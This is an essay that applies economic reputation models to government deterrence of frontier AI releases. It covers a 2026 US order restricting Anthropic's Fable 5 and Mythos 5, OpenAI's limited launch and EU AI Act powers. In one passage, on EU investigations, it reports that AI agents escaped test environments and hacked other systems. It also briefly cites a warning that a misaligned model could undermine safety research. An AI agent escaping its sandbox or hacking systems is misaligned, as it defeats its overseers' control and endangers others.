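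But developers could not tell what the government would allow. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement ten days before the letter arrived. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Developers could learn from the order that the government might act against them, but not how to avoid this except by asking first.

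That may have been enough for the government's purposes. If the only safe course is to ask, the government gets to see every important model before release. But a developer that receives approval can't be sure it will last.

### Resolve, hostility or retreat

Another developer could explain the June order in at least three ways. The government might be determined to stop any dangerous model, it might have a quarrel with Anthropic, or it might have acted hastily and then backed down.

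OpenAI's next launch is the best evidence that the order made other developers more careful. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the government had requested the limited release and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports these statements and calls it certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic.

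OpenAI very likely had noticed, but it had other reasons to agree. It was already discussing its plans with the government, and it described the limited release as the strongest path to a broad one. The executive order had also called for this kind of cooperation before the government acted against anyone. Nobody can tell from a single launch how much each reason mattered. Because OpenAI agreed, nobody learned what the government would have done if the company had refused.

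An earlier dispute makes hostility to Anthropic a serious alternative. In February, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. He called the decision final, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

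The government punished Anthropic in February for restricting what its model could do, and in June for restricting it too little. Other developers learned nearly opposite lessons about safety from the two disputes, whose most obvious common feature was the company. The Center for American Progress cites the hostility between the government and Anthropic as a reason not to give the government the benefit of the doubt, although it allows that the June action may have been legitimate.

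Suppose a rival developer had seen a 10 per cent chance that the government would stop anybody's dangerous model, a 20 per cent chance that it would act only against Anthropic, and a 70 per cent chance that it would act against no one. The June order rules out the last possibility, so the rival should now put the chance of a fight over its own dangerous model at one in three. Anthropic should expect another fight under either remaining possibility, so the order deters Anthropic much more than it deters other developers.

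The request to OpenAI makes general resolve somewhat more likely again, since it shows that the government was also willing to delay a model from a company it was on better terms with. But a government gives up very little by making a request, so an order against OpenAI would have been much stronger evidence.

The third explanation is that the government retreated. The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5, and reports that the government's own testers considered both Anthropic's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A developer who believes this could conclude that the controls were a mistake and that the government used the new filter as an excuse to lift them. The official explanation is that the risk had fallen. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*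 reports that Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented".

In the Kreps–Wilson model, an incumbent can only fight or acquiesce, and a single acquiescence ruins its reputation. But an incumbent that stops fighting after the entrant has made concessions isn't clearly weak, and the next developer may care more about how long the fight lasted. Users lost Fable 5 for 19 days. For GPT-5.6, 12 days passed between the limited preview and the report, on 8 July, that the government had cleared a broad launch. In time alone, a developer lost about a week more by launching without clearance than by doing as the government asked. If later developers expect fights to be this short, they have little to lose and *b* is close to 1.

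### Whether the government had the power to fight

Developers also had to judge whether the courts would let the government carry out such a threat. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the June order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software as not being an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

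The controls ended before a court ruled on the matter, so the doubt remains. That doubt may not encourage developers much, because a company that expects to win a lawsuit still has to keep its model offline until the court rules, and a few months is a long time in this industry.

Courts have reached mixed results in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated for speech, as reported in MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation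 by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

These rulings gave other developers evidence for the hostility explanation, because one court had found that the government was punishing a particular company for what it said. They also showed that the threat had some legal force, because the other court had confirmed that the government could keep a company out of military work.

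The sanction was also narrower than the one Hegseth had announced. Anthropic's chief executive reported in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the official letter, which arrived on 4 March, covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A developer who compared the two would have reason to discount the next announcement.

### From one order to a licensing system

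In the months after June, the government began to make its single intervention a regular practice. Its officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House in early August to settle how it would review new models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had kept the resulting framework secret. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

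The companies at that meeting now had some idea what the government would not tolerate. A small developer that wasn't there had to guess from how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI, and might reasonably decide that its models were too weak to matter. The government's reputation therefore probably differs from one developer to another. This can't happen in Selten's game because every entrant sees the same record.

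In October, the White House and some leading companies released a voluntary document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a step towards a standard for industry self-regulation. The commitment could make later fights more informative, because everyone can recognise a breach of a public promise. But the government might not punish a breach, and it could use the document's voluntary status as an excuse.

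The executive order disclaims compulsory licensing, and an article in Just Security predicted that the courts would immediately block any attempt to impose it without a legal basis. The framework therefore relies partly on companies' belief that refusing would lead to something like the June order, although its supporters can fairly argue that the government no longer needs a fearsome reputation if companies cooperate willingly.

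### Whether the same decision-maker will be there next time

Selten's chain has one manager who plans for all 20 towns, whereas American AI policy in 2026 came from the White House, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, and judges could overrule any of them. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the June order. A developer may therefore have learned more about how Lutnick would act in future than about how the government as a whole would.

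AI policies have also tended not to survive a change of president. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule placing export controls on the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. So a developer planning a model for 2030 would have little reason to worry about a limit a president set in 2026.

A change of president matters less if the most important systems arrive as soon as the AI Futures Project expects, since the next president takes office only in January 2029. The more immediate problem is that a single administration can change its mind. The current one disclaimed licensing on 2 June, imposed a licence requirement on one company on 12 June and dropped it on 30 June. To developers, it looks like an incumbent whose type changes too often for past fights to be much help in predicting the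 next one.

### Developers beyond the state's reach

The June order worked quickly because Anthropic is an American company that obeys American law. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's demonstration of a software flaw. A letter from Lutnick could not have made Moonshot withdraw it.

Foreign developers could still learn something from the order. It showed that the United States took the cyber abilities of AI models seriously, and a government willing to inconvenience its own companies over them might do more to companies in a rival country. But it would use different tools against foreign developers, such as sanctions or sabotage, and the order's success against Anthropic is little evidence of whether those would work. Foreign developers might even welcome the order, since it took an American competitor off the market for nearly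 three weeks.

This also affects American developers. If a state can fight only its own companies, each of them can argue that stopping it would merely give the market to a foreign competitor. The more the government is persuaded by that argument, the less likely it is to fight, and developers know this.

### A published rule in Europe

The European Union's powers, by contrast, are set out in law. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026).

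In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

Other developers would learn more about their own risk from an investigation of this kind than they did from the June order. The Commission would be applying a published law and would have to say what it thought the companies had done wrong. It would also be pursuing two rivals at once, so hostility to one of them would be a poor explanation.

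The fine alone may not deter developers. If releasing a model early brings in extra profit worth 10 per cent of a company's turnover, the company still keeps 7 per cent after paying the maximum fine of 3 per cent. Restricting access to the European market is a more serious threat because it also takes away part of the gain.

The AI Act also allows, but does not require, the Commission to use these powers. Developers can learn from the law the most that the Commission could do to them, but they have to guess how much it would do. The planned investigations may not settle this. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law. If the Commission dropped its case for that reason, developers would learn about the limits of the law but hardly anything about the Commission's resolve.

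## What the reputation would cost the state

A government that wants developers to take its threats seriously has to pay for every fight, including fights with developers that were never going to back down. Milgrom and Roberts worked out how much an incumbent can afford. If ρ is the discount factor and *s* is the share of undeterrable entrants, the cost of a fight, divided by the gain from deterring one entrant, can be at most

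ρ(1 − *s*) / [1 − ρ(1 − *s*)].

A state's net loss is what it loses by fighting instead of giving way, minus any harm the fight itself prevents. Its net gain is the harm it avoids when a developer stays behind the line, minus the value of any useful work the developer gives up. Both are hard to measure, but the formula shows how large one can be relative to the other.

### How expensive a fight can be

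Here ρ can stand for the chance that the government will still be in office when the next developer reaches its line. A government expects nine more encounters on average if ρ is 0.9, three if it is 0.75, and one if it is 0.5. The table shows the most a government can lose in a fight, as a multiple of what it gains from deterring one developer.

| Undeterrable developers | One more encounter expected (ρ = 0.5) | Three more (ρ = 0.75) | Nine more (ρ = 0.9) |
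|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Suppose the government expects nine more encounters. If it can deter every developer, all nine will be quiet, so a fight now is worthwhile as long as the government loses no more than nine times what it gains from one quiet encounter. If three developers in ten will cross the line regardless, it will soon have to fight again, and the limit on what it can lose in each fight drops to 1.7 times the gain. If six in ten will, most encounters are fights, and the limit is a little over half the gain. If nine in ten will, the limit is a tenth of the gain, which might allow a warning letter but would not allow an attack on a data centre.

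A government that expects to leave office soon can justify a much smaller loss to stop a developer. If every developer can be deterred, going from nine expected encounters to one cuts the limit on that loss from 9 to 1. Developers can work this out, so one whose project the government could stop only at a large loss has a reason to wait for that government's last months.

The drop is smaller if the government cares about its successor, who probably inherits some of the reputation, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest. But few governments will accept large losses for a reputation that their political opponents may get to use instead.

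These limits are also generous, because they assume that a single fight convinces every later developer.

### What the June 2026 shutdown cost

The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows the harm even a short fight can do. Most of the evidence is about who lost access rather than how much money they lost.

The best-documented customer is Legion LegalTech, the company with Canadian staff that sued to overturn the order. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. A company asking a judge for urgent help has a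 strong incentive to describe its losses this way, and the controls ended before a court could test the claim.

Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This is one reason 18 days of the company's revenue would be a poor estimate of the damage. Some customers presumably switched to an older model and lost little, while others may have lost work worth far more than their subscription.

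The government also took a security tool away from its own staff. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency could no longer use Mythos 5. An unnamed American official said that they included the agency's red teams, which try to break into its own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The agency may have kept earlier versions of the model. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, so the order also interrupted research into how dangerous they were.

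Anthropic later told investors that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*, 2026), so the larger danger was that private customers would become nervous. On the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that customers left. If customers did leave, the state would lose tax revenue as well.

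### What it cost in allies' trust

In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU lost it within days. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that until then almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the US order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

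Politicians in several countries demanded home-grown AI. The order does not fully explain these demands, since the European Commission had published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some researchers in Europe wanted massive joint investment, while others thought that Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

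Working relationships seem to have held up better than political ones. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter against the restrictions within a week, but the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judges that trust between European and American cyber specialists remained robust. In another disappointment, Anthropic reportedly declined in September to give Britain's institute early access to Mythos 5.1, although similar American organisations received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions fears of growing protectionism among American developers. The decision was the company's and may have had nothing to do with the June order.

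The reputation may reduce the state's leverage in the long run. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, interviewed in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), thinks that acting alone may strengthen Washington's position for now but encourage allies to depend on it less. Each cut-off gives foreign governments and companies a reason to rely less on the supplier, so that the next one hurts them less, whereas a price war in Milgrom and Roberts's model hurts the tenth entrant as much as the first.

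This would take years. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so most allies currently have no alternative.

### Retaliation by another state

A company can sue the government, but a rival state can retaliate with cyberattacks, trade restrictions or force. Even a small risk of war can outweigh all the other losses. Suppose that deterring one foreign project is worth 1, and that sabotaging a project brings a direct loss of 1 and a 1 per cent risk of a war that would bring a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 1 + 10 = 11. A government that expects nine more encounters would gain only 9, even if it deterred every rival. Ten such attacks would raise the chance of at least one war to nearly 10 per cent.

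Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include preventive war in a list of AI risks that could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. If governments believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, they have a reason to attack a country about to build it. That reason is stronger if the country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

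Sabotage is also easy to misread. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing to AGI as a policy in which a country avoids slowing its own developers and tries to slow everybody else's. A state that sabotages foreign projects while its own continue at full speed is doing both. Its rivals can't tell whether it is enforcing a safety limit or trying to win, and if they suspect it is trying to win, they have little reason to comply. The state could make the safety explanation more believable by holding its own developers to the same limit, but it would then bear the losses from fighting them as well.

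### Developers that will cross the line anyway

The share of undeterrable developers matters so much in the table because a state with a reputation for always fighting must fight them too. Milgrom and Roberts note that this group can include entrants against whom a fight would fail. In AI, such an entrant might be a laboratory with enough spare hardware to survive sabotage, or a group that has already published its model's weights and has no business for the state to close.

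Nobody knows what share of AI developers are undeterrable, but a state can change the share it faces by choosing which developers its threat covers. Suppose that 60 per cent of all developers are undeterrable, but only 10 per cent of those under the state's own laws. With ρ at 0.9, a promise to fight everyone is worth keeping only if a fight costs less than 0.56 times the gain from a deterred developer. If the promise covers only domestic developers, the limit rises to 4.3 times that gain. The British shipping cartels may have limited their threats in a similar way. The drawback is that foreign developers can then do as they like.

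### Fights begun on mistaken evidence

Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the June order followed a 24-hour scramble. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken his researchers' report about Fable 5 to the Treasury secretary. It is unclear whether any third party checked the report first.

If Anthropic is right that even its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one working exploit in the report, the government shut down a model for doing something anybody could have done with a cheaper one. Anthropic is not a neutral source, though, and the government never published its own case.

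Fighting a developer that obeyed the rules hurts the state as much as fighting one that broke them. It can also weaken deterrence, because developers learn that obeying may not protect them. Suppose a developer gains 1 by crossing the line unopposed and loses 1 if the state fights. It will cross if the risk of a fight is below 50 per cent. If a developer that obeys still has a 20 per cent chance of suffering the same loss by mistake, obeying is worth −0.2 instead of 0, and the developer will cross if the risk is below 60 per cent. In the Kreps–Wilson model, if developers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the state is strong, this change raises the number of remaining encounters needed for the threat to work from 10 to 14.

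A state that acts quickly on private reports also gives companies a way to hurt their competitors. Rasser objects to any process in which the government takes one technology company's word over another's, but does not accuse Amazon of trying to hurt a competitor. Researchers who find a flaw may also hesitate to report it if the likely result is a worldwide shutdown.

### Work that moves out of sight

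Some developers might respond to a tough state by moving abroad, though large ones would find it harder to leave because their data centres can't move. The evidence from June is mostly about customers. David Linthicum, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries, but he also expected the standoff to end within 48 hours.

Hiding the work is easier, and a rule about releases gives a developer a reason to keep its best model in-house, where the model can still do a great deal. Anthropic's prospectus says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Chatham House says that stopping a model just before release does nothing to slow the development behind it. A state could therefore see fewer dangerous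 releases and conclude that its reputation was working, when the risk had only moved inside the laboratories.

### Useful work that never happens

A threat that deters developers from releasing a dangerous model may also deter them from releasing harmless ones, especially if they can't tell where the line is. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That prediction came from the company under attack, and releases did continue. A smaller but better documented loss is that Fable 5's new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

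These losses reduce the gain from deterrence, which can decide whether a reputation is worthwhile. Suppose that one deterred model in five would have done harm worth 10, and that each of the other four would have brought benefits worth 1. Deterring a model is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average. If a fight leaves the state worse off by 3, the ratio of that loss to the average gain is 2.5. That is too high for a reputation to be worthwhile if the state expects nine more encounters and three developers in ten can't be deterred. If the state could let the harmless models through, the average gain would be 2 and the ratio would be 1.5, which is just low enough.

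### A bad case that the state can't drop

A government can also persist in a mistake to protect its reputation, and the more valuable the reputation, the larger the loss it will accept. Suppose the government expects its reputation to be worth 9 over the coming years and believes that giving way once would destroy it. It would then rather lose 8 in a fight than give way, even after its own experts had concluded that the developer had done nothing dangerous.

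In June, Anthropic's concessions gave the government a way out of this problem. An independent review could offer a more honest one by showing other developers that the government backed down because the evidence didn't hold up, not because it lost its will. But an easy way out would also let developers hope to talk the state out of a fight.

### Cheaper ways to keep developers behind the line

A law can require officials to act whenever a developer crosses a defined line. If developers believe officials will obey the law, the first developer has as much reason to stay behind the line as the tenth, so the state doesn't need a record of past fights. Such a law replaces reputation as long as developers expect it to stay in force. The EU's AI Act permits the Commission to act but doesn't require it to, so it doesn't fully replace reputation. A strict duty also worsens the problem of bad cases,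 because officials would have to fight those too.

Developers would have learned more from a general rule, even one without a duty to act, than from a letter to one company. The Harvard Law Review suggests that the Commerce Department could in principle have placed the models on its list of controlled technologies. An entry that described a level of capability would have applied to every developer's models.

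Penalties can also be automatic. A developer might have to deposit a large sum before training a model and get it back only if an outside tester certifies that the model stayed within the limits. The state would then not have to shut anything down, and would lose little by enforcing the rule. If the deposit is larger than the profit from exceeding the limits, the state doesn't need a reputation for toughness. If it is smaller, a rich developer will treat it as a fee and forfeit it. The scheme doesn't work on a foreign laboratory that never paid a deposit, and it requires a tester with a reputation for honesty.

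Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of advanced models. It would have its own emergency legal powers and remedies milder than a shutdown, and it would apply the same process to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers. The usual objection is that the industry or the president would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the present system is worse, since companies' unchecked claims can determine what the government does.

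An agency would still depend on reputation, but it could build one more easily because it stays when presidents leave. If three developers in ten can't be deterred, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly triples the loss the state can justify taking in a fight. Equal treatment would also make it harder to dismiss a fight as a private quarrel. But an agency that doesn't have to answer to angry allies or stranded customers may fight too readily.

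The state could also reduce the harm it suffers from each fight. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the June order would have spared most American customers. The ability to block a single dangerous function would have spared even more. If six developers in ten are undeterrable, even a very patient state loses by building a reputation when the harm from each fight exceeds two-thirds of the gain from deterring one developer. Reducing that harm may then be the only way to make a reputation worthwhile. If the harm falls so far that the state would rather fight than give way in a single encounter, it no longer needs the reputation. But a fight must still hurt the developer, because an order so precise that it barely inconveniences the company deters hardly anyone.

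The state could also reward developers who stay behind the line with computing power, contracts or faster approval. For the developer with 1 to gain and 1 to lose, a reward of 0.5 lowers the highest risk of a fight it will accept from 50 to 25 per cent. With a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the state, the threat then works with as few as 5 encounters left, instead of 10. A large enough reward can even persuade a developer to stay behind the line when it would profit from crossing despite a fight.

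Rewards depend on a different reputation, one for keeping promises. The state also has to pay developers who would have behaved anyway, and rewards can attract people who threaten to cross the line just so they will be paid to stop, as Adolph Segal seems to have done with his sugar refineries.

### Whether the stakes justify the cost

The best argument for building the reputation anyway is that a single dangerous system could do enormous harm. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The public would bear any losses that the developer and its insurers could not pay for, so a developer has too little reason of its own to be careful.

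Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10,000, so deterring it is worth 100. If the state fights too late to stop one such system and loses 5, the ratio of cost to gain is 0.05. This is within every limit in the table, though only just in the worst case.

But a state that can still stop such a system would accept a loss of 5 to avoid an expected loss of 100 even if no other developer were watching. Enormous stakes are therefore a good reason to fight the most dangerous systems, but a weaker reason to fight lesser ones to deter later developers. A reputation for fighting helps most when developers doubt that the state sees the danger, or when the state expects to be unable to stop a project once it has begun.

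The case against deterrence is that it may only delay the danger, while risking war. Chatham House's experts doubt that restrictions can fully prevent a valuable technology from spreading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catastrophic risks can arise at many stages, including long after the first AGI, so keeping one system from being built doesn't end the danger. They prefer international cooperation but accept that carefully designed deterrence might help.

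If deterring the system in the example only delays it by six months, and safety researchers use that time to reduce the expected loss by 5 per cent, the gain falls from 100 to 5. The loss from the same failed fight now equals the gain, a ratio of 1. Fighting is then no longer worthwhile for the state if six in ten developers cannot be deterred, or if three in ten cannot be and the government expects only one more encounter.

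People disagree about how much a delay is worth. Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need more capable systems to study, and will eventually need them as assistants, so slowing AI down slows safety research too. If so, a six-month delay might reduce the expected loss by much less than 5 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing would make safety research less likely to succeed, in which case the delay could be worth considerably more.
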